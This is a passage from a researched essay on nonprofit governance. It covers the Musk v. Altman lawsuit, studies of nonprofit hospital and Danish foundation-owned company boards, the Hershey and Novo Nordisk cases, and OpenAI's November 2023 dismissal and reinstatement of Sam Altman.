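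On this basis, Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026 that Musk had standing to enforce the terms of his gifts. OpenAI objected that he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the donated money and take the donor's advice on where to send it. She answered that denying such donors standing would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

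Donors still have only a narrow right to sue. A gift may create a trust that the donor can enforce if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given to OpenAI on condition that it stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and the judge left it to trial to decide whether he had attached those conditions. She had already dismissed the claims he brought on behalf of the nonprofit. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, but he had less power to challenge its directors' general conduct than Tornetta had at Tesla with nine shares.

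### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and turning it into a business to enrich themselves. His best evidence included notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after the two men had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that if they formed a commercial company three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI answered that Musk himself had wanted to control OpenAI and attach it to Tesla, and its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that his money came without conditions, Michigan Public reported.

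Of the 26 claims in the original complaint, the jury decided two against OpenAI and its leaders: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). Another claim was that Microsoft knowingly assisted the breach.

In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up his claim to any personal award. According to OpenAI, he had been seeking more than $100 billion for himself from the nonprofit he said he was protecting. He now asked the court to return all improper gains to the nonprofit, undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. He also asked it to remove Altman and Brockman as officers of the commercial company and to issue a permanent order, under its continuing supervision, holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and openness.

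OpenAI objected that he was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had said he could not do. Donors' lawsuits are awkward because donors either ask for their money back, which takes it from the charity, or seek money for the charity, which is the attorney general's job.

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or should have known, of the harm. The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for breach of trust, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim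 against Microsoft.

Musk said he could not have known the full extent of the change until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI argued that he knew enough by 2019, when it publicly announced its commercial arm. Altman had sent him draft terms for it in August 2018, and Musk did not reply. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

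The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the verdict and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether anybody had broken it, and they did not consider what OpenAI's mission requires of its directors. Both sides overstated the verdict. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, The Decoder (2026) reported. The directors owe the same duties as before,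 and because the attorneys general were not parties to the case, the verdict doesn't prevent them from enforcing those duties. The January ruling on standing may also help other donors, at least those who put their conditions in writing, but other judges need not follow it.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case about competition law. The appeal looks difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of the change. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought that such findings are very rarely open to appeal. Even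 a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial.

Time limits are useful because without them a rival could hold an old grievance until a lawsuit would do the most damage, and Musk had founded xAI before he sued. But they work poorly when a charity changes gradually. A donor who sued in 2019 would have found it hard to prove a breach, because the company capped its investors' returns and promised to put its mission ahead of them. The jury's verdict implies that the time limit had already been running for years when the caps were removed. A donor has two or three years to sue from the first clear warning, but the effects of an AI developer's decisions on humanity may take much longer to appear.

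## Do boards without shareholders perform worse? Evidence from hospitals and foundation-owned companies

Charities lack most of the checks that shareholders have on a company's directors. If those checks do much good, organisations without them should be worse run. One test is to compare American nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which do much the same work. Another is to look at Northern Europe, where nonprofit foundations control many large companies and nobody can vote out the foundations' directors.

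### What costs a hospital's chief executive the job

Brickley and Van Horn (2002), in *Managerial Incentives in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied the chief executives of a large sample of nonprofit hospitals between 1991 and 1995. Chief executives tended to earn more when their hospital's return on assets (its profit divided by the value of what it owns) was higher, and were more likely to lose their jobs when it was lower. The study found no evidence that boards explicitly rewarded altruistic work, such as treating people who cannot pay. Poor financial results seemed to endanger a chief executive's job more at nonprofit hospitals than at for-profit ones.

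That last comparison is shaky. Malani and Choi (2004) pointed out in *Are Non-Profit Firms Simply For-Profits in Disguise?* that only 6% of the hospitals in it were for-profit, and Brickley and Van Horn had no pay data for those hospitals. Malani and Choi instead studied 2,700 nursing homes, two-thirds of them for-profit. Financial results affected executives' pay less at the nonprofit homes but affected their job security more. Malani and Choi attribute this to tax law. The IRS may penalise a charity that ties bonuses to profit, so a board that wants profit has to rely on the threat of dismissal. They conclude that nonprofit boards behave as if they cared about profit as much as other boards do. But a board might also reward profit just because it can measure it, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and Malani and Choi do not claim to know which explanation is right.

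*Hospital Governance, Performance Objectives, and Organizational Form* (Eldenburg, Hermalin and colleagues, 2001) found more difference between the two kinds of board. The final version, published in 2004, covered 486 for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals in California from 1980 to 1996. Directors left more often when a hospital performed poorly or gave little uncompensated care (treatment that nobody pays for). Chief executives left more often when the hospital performed poorly, spent a lot on administration or gave a great deal of uncompensated care. The strength of these effects varied with ownership, and Eldenburg and colleagues concluded that different kinds of hospital board pursue different goals.

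The results suggest that some boards respond to more than profit. But directors also leave because they retire or move away, so a link between departures and free care does not show that anyone was dismissed over it.

The newest and most detailed evidence suggests that nonprofit hospital boards hold chief executives accountable more for profit than for the mission. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, followed 2,003 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018 and sorted them into five groups by profit margin. In the most profitable group, 10.8% of chief executives left each year, compared with 15.4% in the least profitable. Moving from the bottom group to the top also raised a chief executive's pay by about 13%. Pay did not respond to death rates, readmissions or spending on charity care. Dismissals mostly didn't either, although chief executives were more likely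 to leave when more patients said they would not recommend the hospital. Turnover among directors averaged 13% a year and was only about one percentage point higher in the least profitable group than in the most profitable.

Boards may watch profit more closely when money is short. *Does Managed Care Change the Mission of Nonprofit Hospitals?* covers about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals from 1992 to 1996, when insurers were putting pressure on hospitals' income by bargaining hard over prices. On average, executives' pay was only very weakly linked to profit. Where these insurers became more common, the link grew stronger and more executives left, especially at hospitals with low profits and heavy debts. This is worrying for any mission-driven organisation that needs a lot of money.

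### Weaker boards and better care

Lewellen and colleagues also compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with those of 14 publicly traded for-profit systems. An outside director here is one who does not work for the system.

| | Nonprofit systems | For-profit systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directors | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Typical outside director's annual pay | None | $270,000 |
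| Typical outside director's shareholding | None | $594,000 |
| Outside directors who have worked in healthcare | 39% | 61% |
| Outside directors who have worked in a hospital | 25% | 47% |

Karnofsky's description of nonprofit boards fits a board of twenty unpaid people, most of whom have never worked in healthcare, fairly well. Nonprofits may need large boards to raise funds or represent several groups, but large boards also find supervision harder.

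Nonprofit hospitals have no shares to buy, but a hospital system can still take one over by gaining control of its board by agreement. Systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for comparable nonprofits was about two percentage points lower. Among hospitals with poor finances, nonprofits were half as likely as for-profits to be taken over. A takeover threatens a nonprofit's chief executive, who became almost twice as likely to leave in the year it happened and the two years after. But neither bad care nor a lack of charity made a takeover more likely.

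State oversight accounts for more than half of the difference in takeover rates. The gap was 1.1 percentage points in states that did not require anyone to approve the acquisition of a nonprofit, and 3.7 points in states where an attorney general, a court or a health department had to approve it. These rules protect charities from buyers who might abandon the mission, but they also protect bad managers. In the stricter states, nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were more likely to close.

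Nonprofit hospitals seem to treat their patients better than for-profit hospitals do, although the evidence above suggests they would treat them worse. Lewellen and colleagues combined death rates, readmissions and patients' opinions into one index on which the average hospital scores about zero. Nonprofits averaged 0.08 and for-profits −0.29. Nonprofits also admitted somewhat more patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, which usually pays hospitals less than the treatment costs. Charity care made up about the same share of expenses at nonprofits (1.7%) and for-profits (1.8%).

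Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals may differ for reasons unrelated to their boards, such as the neighbourhoods they serve. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, came closer to showing cause and effect by using changes in state laws on when nonprofit hospitals may become for-profit. They found that a for-profit orientation reduced spending on emergency rooms and Medicaid patients and shifted attention towards revenue. Part of the burden fell on nearby nonprofit hospitals, which then received more emergency visits. In Lewellen and colleagues' data, the quality index also fell by about 0.13 after a hospital became for-profit.

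A hospital's legal form affects how it treats patients, even though its board hardly rewards or punishes anyone for that treatment. Perhaps doctors and managers who care about patients choose nonprofit hospitals. The fact that nobody at a nonprofit can get rich by cutting care may also help. For-profit hospital systems give their chief executives large shareholdings, with a median value of $27.2 million, while nonprofits have no shares to give. Either way, the hospitals' results are better evidence that Hansmann's non-distribution constraint works than that nonprofit boards do.

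### Companies that belong to foundations

A hospital that neglects its finances can often turn to taxpayers or donors, but the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg have to compete for customers worldwide, even though a nonprofit controls each of them. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, call such nonprofits industrial foundations. A founder near the end of his career typically gives a foundation a controlling stake in his company, and under Danish law he can never take it back. He chooses the first directors, and the board generally chooses their successors. The Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882, is an exception because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board.

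Such foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies when Hansmann and Thomsen wrote. They are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business.

Hansmann and Thomsen's summary of earlier studies suggests that companies owned by Danish industrial foundations are, on average, roughly as profitable as comparable companies with ordinary investors. Standard theories of corporate governance predict that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the foundations' directors receive a fixed fee, hold no share options and cannot lose their seats to a shareholder vote or a hostile bidder.

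Danish industrial foundations also survive five times longer than other companies and do better in a crisis, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015). In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that, compared with other companies, foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less, replace their managers less often and score higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

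Foundations probably extend companies' lives by less than the difference in lifespan suggests. A founder who hands over a company at seventy has usually kept it alive for decades already, and founders have little reason to set up a foundation around a failing business. Survival is also not always the best result for shareholders. A foundation that replaces managers less often may be patient, or it may not be paying attention.

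### Managerial distance

In several Danish industries, foundation-owned companies are much larger than any investor-owned competitor, which makes the two types difficult to compare. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore compared the foundations with one another.

Suppose a foundation owns a brewery whose sales have fallen for three years. If the same people sit on both boards, they have approved every plan that failed and will tend to sympathize with the managers' explanations. If the foundation has separate directors, they see mainly the results, as an outside investor would, and may ask sooner whether the brewery needs new leaders. Hansmann and Thomsen called this separation "managerial distance" in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* and argued that it turns a foundation's directors into "virtual owners" of the company.

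To measure it, they built a single score from several facts about how each foundation and its company are organised, called the Foundation Governance Index in the 2018 version of their work. The score is meant to capture how clearly, objectively and intensely a foundation's structure makes its directors focus on the company's performance, especially its profitability. The features they discuss include independent directors, a separate holding company and the foundation's charitable work. Across 110 Danish companies, those whose foundations scored higher performed better, and the relationship held up in further tests.

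Profit might explain the distance if successful companies can afford more elaborate structures. Hansmann and Thomsen think this is unlikely to account for the whole result, because the differences between foundations seem to have arisen largely independently of how well the companies were doing.

They offer two explanations. Distance may prevent the company's managers from winning over the foundation's directors, or it may encourage the directors to identify with the role the founder gave them of keeping his company successful. They cannot tell from their data which is right, but they find the second explanation more promising because directors with no money at stake need some reason to make an effort.

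The finding suggests that a foundation supervises a company better when their boards are more separate. That is a concern for OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board and the company's board largely overlap. But the finding is about how well foundations oversee a company's performance, which OpenAI's investors already monitor.

### Hershey, 2002

The Milton Hershey School Trust is one of the few American foundations that still control a large company. For nearly a century it has owned a majority of the voting shares in Hershey, the chocolate maker, on behalf of a school that its founder set up for orphans. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell the controlling stake and spread the money over other investments. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) report that Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news.

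Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because he thought it would harm the local community. He won a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the sale. Shortly afterwards the trustees abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff treat the first jump in the share price as a measure of how much the trust's control had lowered Hershey's value. If investors expected Hershey to be worth 25% more under another owner, the trustees had either run it poorly or tolerated managers who did. They estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and count this as a loss to society too. They criticise the attorney general's supervision more than the trustees' decision to sell.

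The loss to shareholders is much clearer than the loss to society. A buyer might have paid more for Hershey because it planned to close the local factory or raise prices, in which case part of the shareholders' gain would have come at the expense of workers or customers. The school would still have had more money after a sale, and it would no longer have depended on one company.

The attorney general argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls his handling of the case outrageous. It says that Hershey had considered selling the company more than once and wanted his wealth to serve the orphans first, but it accepts that a reasonable trustee could have decided either way. By appealing to the public's interest, the attorney general could protect the jobs of voters whom the trust did not exist to serve.

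### Novo Nordisk, 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its controlling stake in Novo Nordisk through an investment company, Novo Holdings. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was trying to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy, and in August it appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar. The company's board then proposed adding some directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The Foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the Foundation's board had failed to agree and that shareholders would meet to elect new directors.

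Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at that meeting on 14 November, according to Novo Nordisk. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* lists five who were to stay: four elected by employees, and the chief executive of Novo Holdings. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and chaired both the Foundation and Novo Holdings. The *Harvard Business Review* had named him the world's best-performing chief executive in 2015.

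The Foundation replaced the company's leadership less than four weeks after the announcement, which dispersed shareholders could not easily have done. A board that nobody can remove may therefore still act decisively against the directors below it. It is harder to say whether the Foundation acted well. It may have been correcting a board that had responded too slowly to competitors, or a former chief executive may have been taking back a company he thought he understood better than his successors did.

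The change also reduced managerial distance, since the Foundation's chair now had to judge a company whose board he led. The Foundation seems to have recognized the problem. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reports that Sørensen planned to stay for two or three years and told investors that this arrangement was "not at all" the governance the Foundation wanted for the future. Novo Holdings announced that Lars Green would replace Sørensen as its chair, although Green also sat on the Foundation's board.

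### How much of this applies to AI companies

The Danish companies are good evidence against the common claim that a business will decay if nobody with money at stake can dismiss its leaders. A foundation that controls OpenAI, or a trust that can elect most of Anthropic's directors, need not make the company badly run. Novo Nordisk also shows that a foundation can use its powers when it disagrees with a board.

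But Danish founders mostly gave away companies that were already profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their structures before anyone knew whether they would make money, and they have needed large amounts of outside money since. A brewery that borrows little can pay for a new plant out of its profits and ignore impatient investors. An AI developer that has to raise billions of dollars for computing power may have to give investors influence in return, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. The hospitals that rewarded their executives more for profit when their income came under pressure may therefore be a better guide to AI companies than Carlsberg.

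Denmark also supervises its industrial foundations under a special law. The foundations must publish annual reports, and regulators have occasionally cut directors' fees that they thought excessive. An American foundation answers mainly to a state attorney general. The Danish companies work in many industries, most of which change slowly compared with AI. Novo Nordisk's two boards came into conflict when the company was competing in the fast-moving market for weight-loss drugs.

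The largest difference is in the foundations' purpose. Under its charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, the Hempel Foundation's first purpose is to continue and develop its companies, and it gives to charity from what is left. Profit is a fair measure of success for a foundation with that purpose, but the OpenAI Foundation may have to hold its company back for the sake of its mission. If managerial distance makes directors think like owners, it could help them notice falling profits without helping them notice a dangerous model.

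There is a little evidence on outcomes other than profit. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports on a study across 28 countries, in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings and remained financially competitive. However, founders who cared about these issues may have been more likely to create foundations, and the ratings depend partly on what companies choose to disclose.

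The hospital studies measure more directly how well organisations serve a mission, and their results favour nonprofits. But researchers can compare thousands of hospitals, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers.

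## Formal and practical power: OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023, and by late the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. The directors had formal authority, meaning the legal right to decide, but lacked practical power, the ability to make a decision hold. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used similar formal authority in 2025, when it lost confidence in its company's board and had a new chair and new directors in place within four weeks.

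### The structure in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled several commercial companies that raised money and employed its staff. The nonprofit's board governed all of them and answered to no shareholders. Investors and employees could own stakes in the commercial side, but OpenAI capped their returns at up to 100 times the sum invested, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

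OpenAI also warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over profit and that it might never make a profit, according to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The operating agreement of the company in which Microsoft invested advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", as quoted in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*.

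Microsoft seems to have thought of itself as an investor in OpenAI rather than a donor. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, its president, Brad Smith, projected that the $13 billion it was putting into OpenAI would return $92 billion, GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Yet Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and Confino (2023) pointed out in *Fortune* three days after the dismissal that Microsoft still couldn't tell OpenAI what to do.

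### From Friday to Tuesday

On 17 November four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, as directors. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he left with Altman.

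A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt by Saturday, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). OpenAI's executives urged the directors to resign. Weekend talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video streaming site Twitch.

On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 signatures, including Murati's and even Sutskever's. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In a report in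 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the Associated Press said it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

Three directors still opposed Altman's return after Sutskever changed his mind. They held a majority on the four-member board, and no shareholder could vote them out, but they settled late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

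The departing directors won some points. Altman returned without a seat on the board, and the new directors commissioned an outside review of what had happened. He regained his seat in March 2024, when the review was finished. In a message to staff on 29 November 2023, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

### What staff, investors and Microsoft could withdraw

None of the groups that opposed the board had a vote on it, but each controlled something that OpenAI needed.

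| Group | What it could withdraw | What it did in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their work | Nearly all threatened to leave |
| Buyers in the share sale | Up to $1 billion or more for existing shares | Left the sale in doubt, then went ahead after Altman's return |
| Microsoft | Computing power and future investment | Offered jobs to OpenAI's staff |

Microsoft made the employees' threat much more credible. Engineers who train large AI models need enormous numbers of computers, and Microsoft had both the computers and the money to employ everyone. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella testified in 2026 that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over, more than twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI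 ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he wanted to keep the team from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

Microsoft could in principle have taken the more drastic step of cutting OpenAI off from its servers, which Altman once told an interviewer would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". But this would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, and had accepted "a massive dependency on OpenAI" for the technology. Hiring OpenAI's staff would have given Microsoft most of what it wanted without shutting anything down.

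OpenAI said in its 2025 letter that Microsoft had never controlled it, which is right as far as formal authority goes. But while Altman was out of office, he and other insiders asked Nadella what he thought of possible new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. The board could have ignored him, as Nadella said, but it had good reason to listen because OpenAI's staff had just nearly left for Microsoft.

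The directors could also have refused to settle and let the company collapse. The staff's letter alleged that the directors had told executives this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That position is less extreme than it sounds, because a nonprofit has to preserve itself only as far as its purpose requires. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that large amounts of computing power were necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever disagreed, and in court he compared AI built without large investment to an ant and AI built with it to a cat.

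The better argument against holding out was that if OpenAI collapsed, most of its staff would have continued the work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them and a board that answered to shareholders. Even directors who did not care whether OpenAI survived could prefer to have Altman return under a new nonprofit board rather than move to Microsoft.

The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever said he was "not excited" about it. A merger would also have depended on employees who could take jobs elsewhere.

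### Why the directors acted

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the outside review, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board's announcement had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

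A board may replace a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it had no alternative, so it is odd to ask whether Altman's conduct mandated removal. Karnofsky's question, whether a new chief executive would be better for the mission, is more useful. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had also joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to want the matter closed. Still, the findings did not simply vindicate him. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

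The former directors gave fuller accounts under oath in 2026. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever confided his worries to her. Newsday (2026) reported that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley described repeated crises and said the directors doubted they could believe what Altman told them. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had prepared a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

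Altman blamed misunderstandings and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury decided the case on its timing and did not have to choose between these accounts. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute, and Sutskever now runs a competing company. But Sutskever holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by discrediting its chief executive.

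The testimony suggests that the review separated trust from safety too sharply. McCauley said OpenAI's structure depended on its managers keeping the board informed, and that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Directors could therefore have thought they couldn't do their job while Altman was in charge, even if they had no complaint about any particular product.

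David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, took a similar view. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that no board should accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on the assumption being true, but the principle seems sound.

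### Why the decision did not hold

A loss of trust may explain why the board dismissed Altman, but not why it took him back four days later. One obvious explanation for his return is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they rushed it without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they did not expect it to destabilise the company. Nadella called it "amateur city" and testified that he was told nothing beforehand and could not get clear reasons afterwards.

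The directors could have prepared for Monday while keeping their plan secret. Secrecy made some sense, since a warning would have given Altman time to organise his supporters. The board had a long document about Altman's conduct but gave the staff little more than one vague sentence. Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". The board had also not secured the support of Murati, its choice to lead the company, who signed the letter against it within three days.

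Critics of OpenAI have stressed the employees' financial interest instead. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a group that planned to buy up to $1 billion of existing shares, possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If employees had sold $1 billion of shares and split the proceeds equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned.

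In 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits told the state's attorney general that money had motivated the staff. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim", and that its "mission-driven employees" had sincerely supported two leaders who had given years to the cause. In *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a former employee who had signed the staff's letter called this "a blatant lie". The employee wrote, "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," and recalled many conversations about how the dismissal would affect the share sale.

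This is one anonymous witness, but the admission is unflattering to the person who made it, and nobody disputes that a share sale was pending. OpenAI was wrong to say that the claim had no support. It would be just as hard to show that money was the only motive. In their letter, quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the staff accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Employees who believed that OpenAI was good for humanity had reason to sign, as did those who wanted to sell shares in December, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people had each motive.

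The signatures are also poor evidence that people trusted Altman. Sutskever signed after spending a year collecting evidence against him. He explained in 2026 that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Murati signed too, despite the complaints she later described in court. The anonymous former employee said many colleagues hadn't trusted Altman even then, but thought they had to choose between signing and "the company dying".

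Even for an engineer who privately thought the board was right, the best choice depended more on what she expected her colleagues to do than on what she thought of Altman. If most of them stayed, she could stay too and keep her shares under a more candid chief executive. If most of them left, she would own nearly worthless shares in a failing company, while Microsoft had a job waiting for her. Once 505 names were public, she could reasonably expect most of her colleagues to leave, and 242 more people signed by the end of the day. Signing also committed them to very little, because the letter said only that they "may choose to resign". The board gave in, so nobody found out how many would have resigned.

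If this is roughly what happened, bad communication and financial interest are parts of one explanation. The directors needed employees to believe on Friday night that their colleagues would stay. A detailed account of Altman's conduct or a promise from the buyers that the share sale would go ahead might have helped then, but by Monday it was probably too late for either.

### The amoral drift argument

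Some legal scholars think better execution would only have postponed the problem. Hart and Zingales, economists who want boards to serve shareholders' wider concerns, coined "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments. Suppose a company refuses to use a profitable but polluting process, and a bidder who plans to use it offers shareholders a high price. Each shareholder may dislike pollution, but with one vote in a million they won't change the result, so they may as well take the money. Either the bid succeeds, or the board adopts the polluting process first to keep bidders away.

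Nobody could buy OpenAI's nonprofit, but according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI had protected itself against the wrong people. It gave stakes in its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, and it needed both far more than it needed ordinary investors. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". An engineer who receives only a salary wants a stable employer, and a supplier who is owed cash wants a customer that survives, but shares give both a reason to prefer faster growth and more risk. Engineers can also cripple a company by walking out, which a shareholder cannot do by selling a share. Start-ups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks rarely lend to them.

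The argument describes very well how power worked at OpenAI, where a board that shareholders could not remove gave way to its staff and main supplier within days. The claim that the staff and supplier were pulling OpenAI towards profit is less secure. If the review is right, the dispute was about neither profit nor speed, and it shows only who would probably win a dispute over them. The chapter presents its reconstruction of the events as speculation. An engineer with no shares, who by the chapter's account would want stability above all, also had a strong reason to sign the staff letter.

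Later events fit the argument somewhat better. Campbell testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products during her years there, and that she worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she left. But OpenAI had been taking Microsoft's money since 2019, so the failed dismissal may have removed an obstacle to a change already under way.

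Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find the fault in the design of the companies' governance. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, then let people whom those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter call the resulting tension "potentially unmanageable". The qualifier "potentially" is important because OpenAI raised money under such a board for more than four years, and one hurried dismissal cannot show that a better-prepared board would also have failed. The dismissal does suggest that a board in this position should expect resistance and plan for it.

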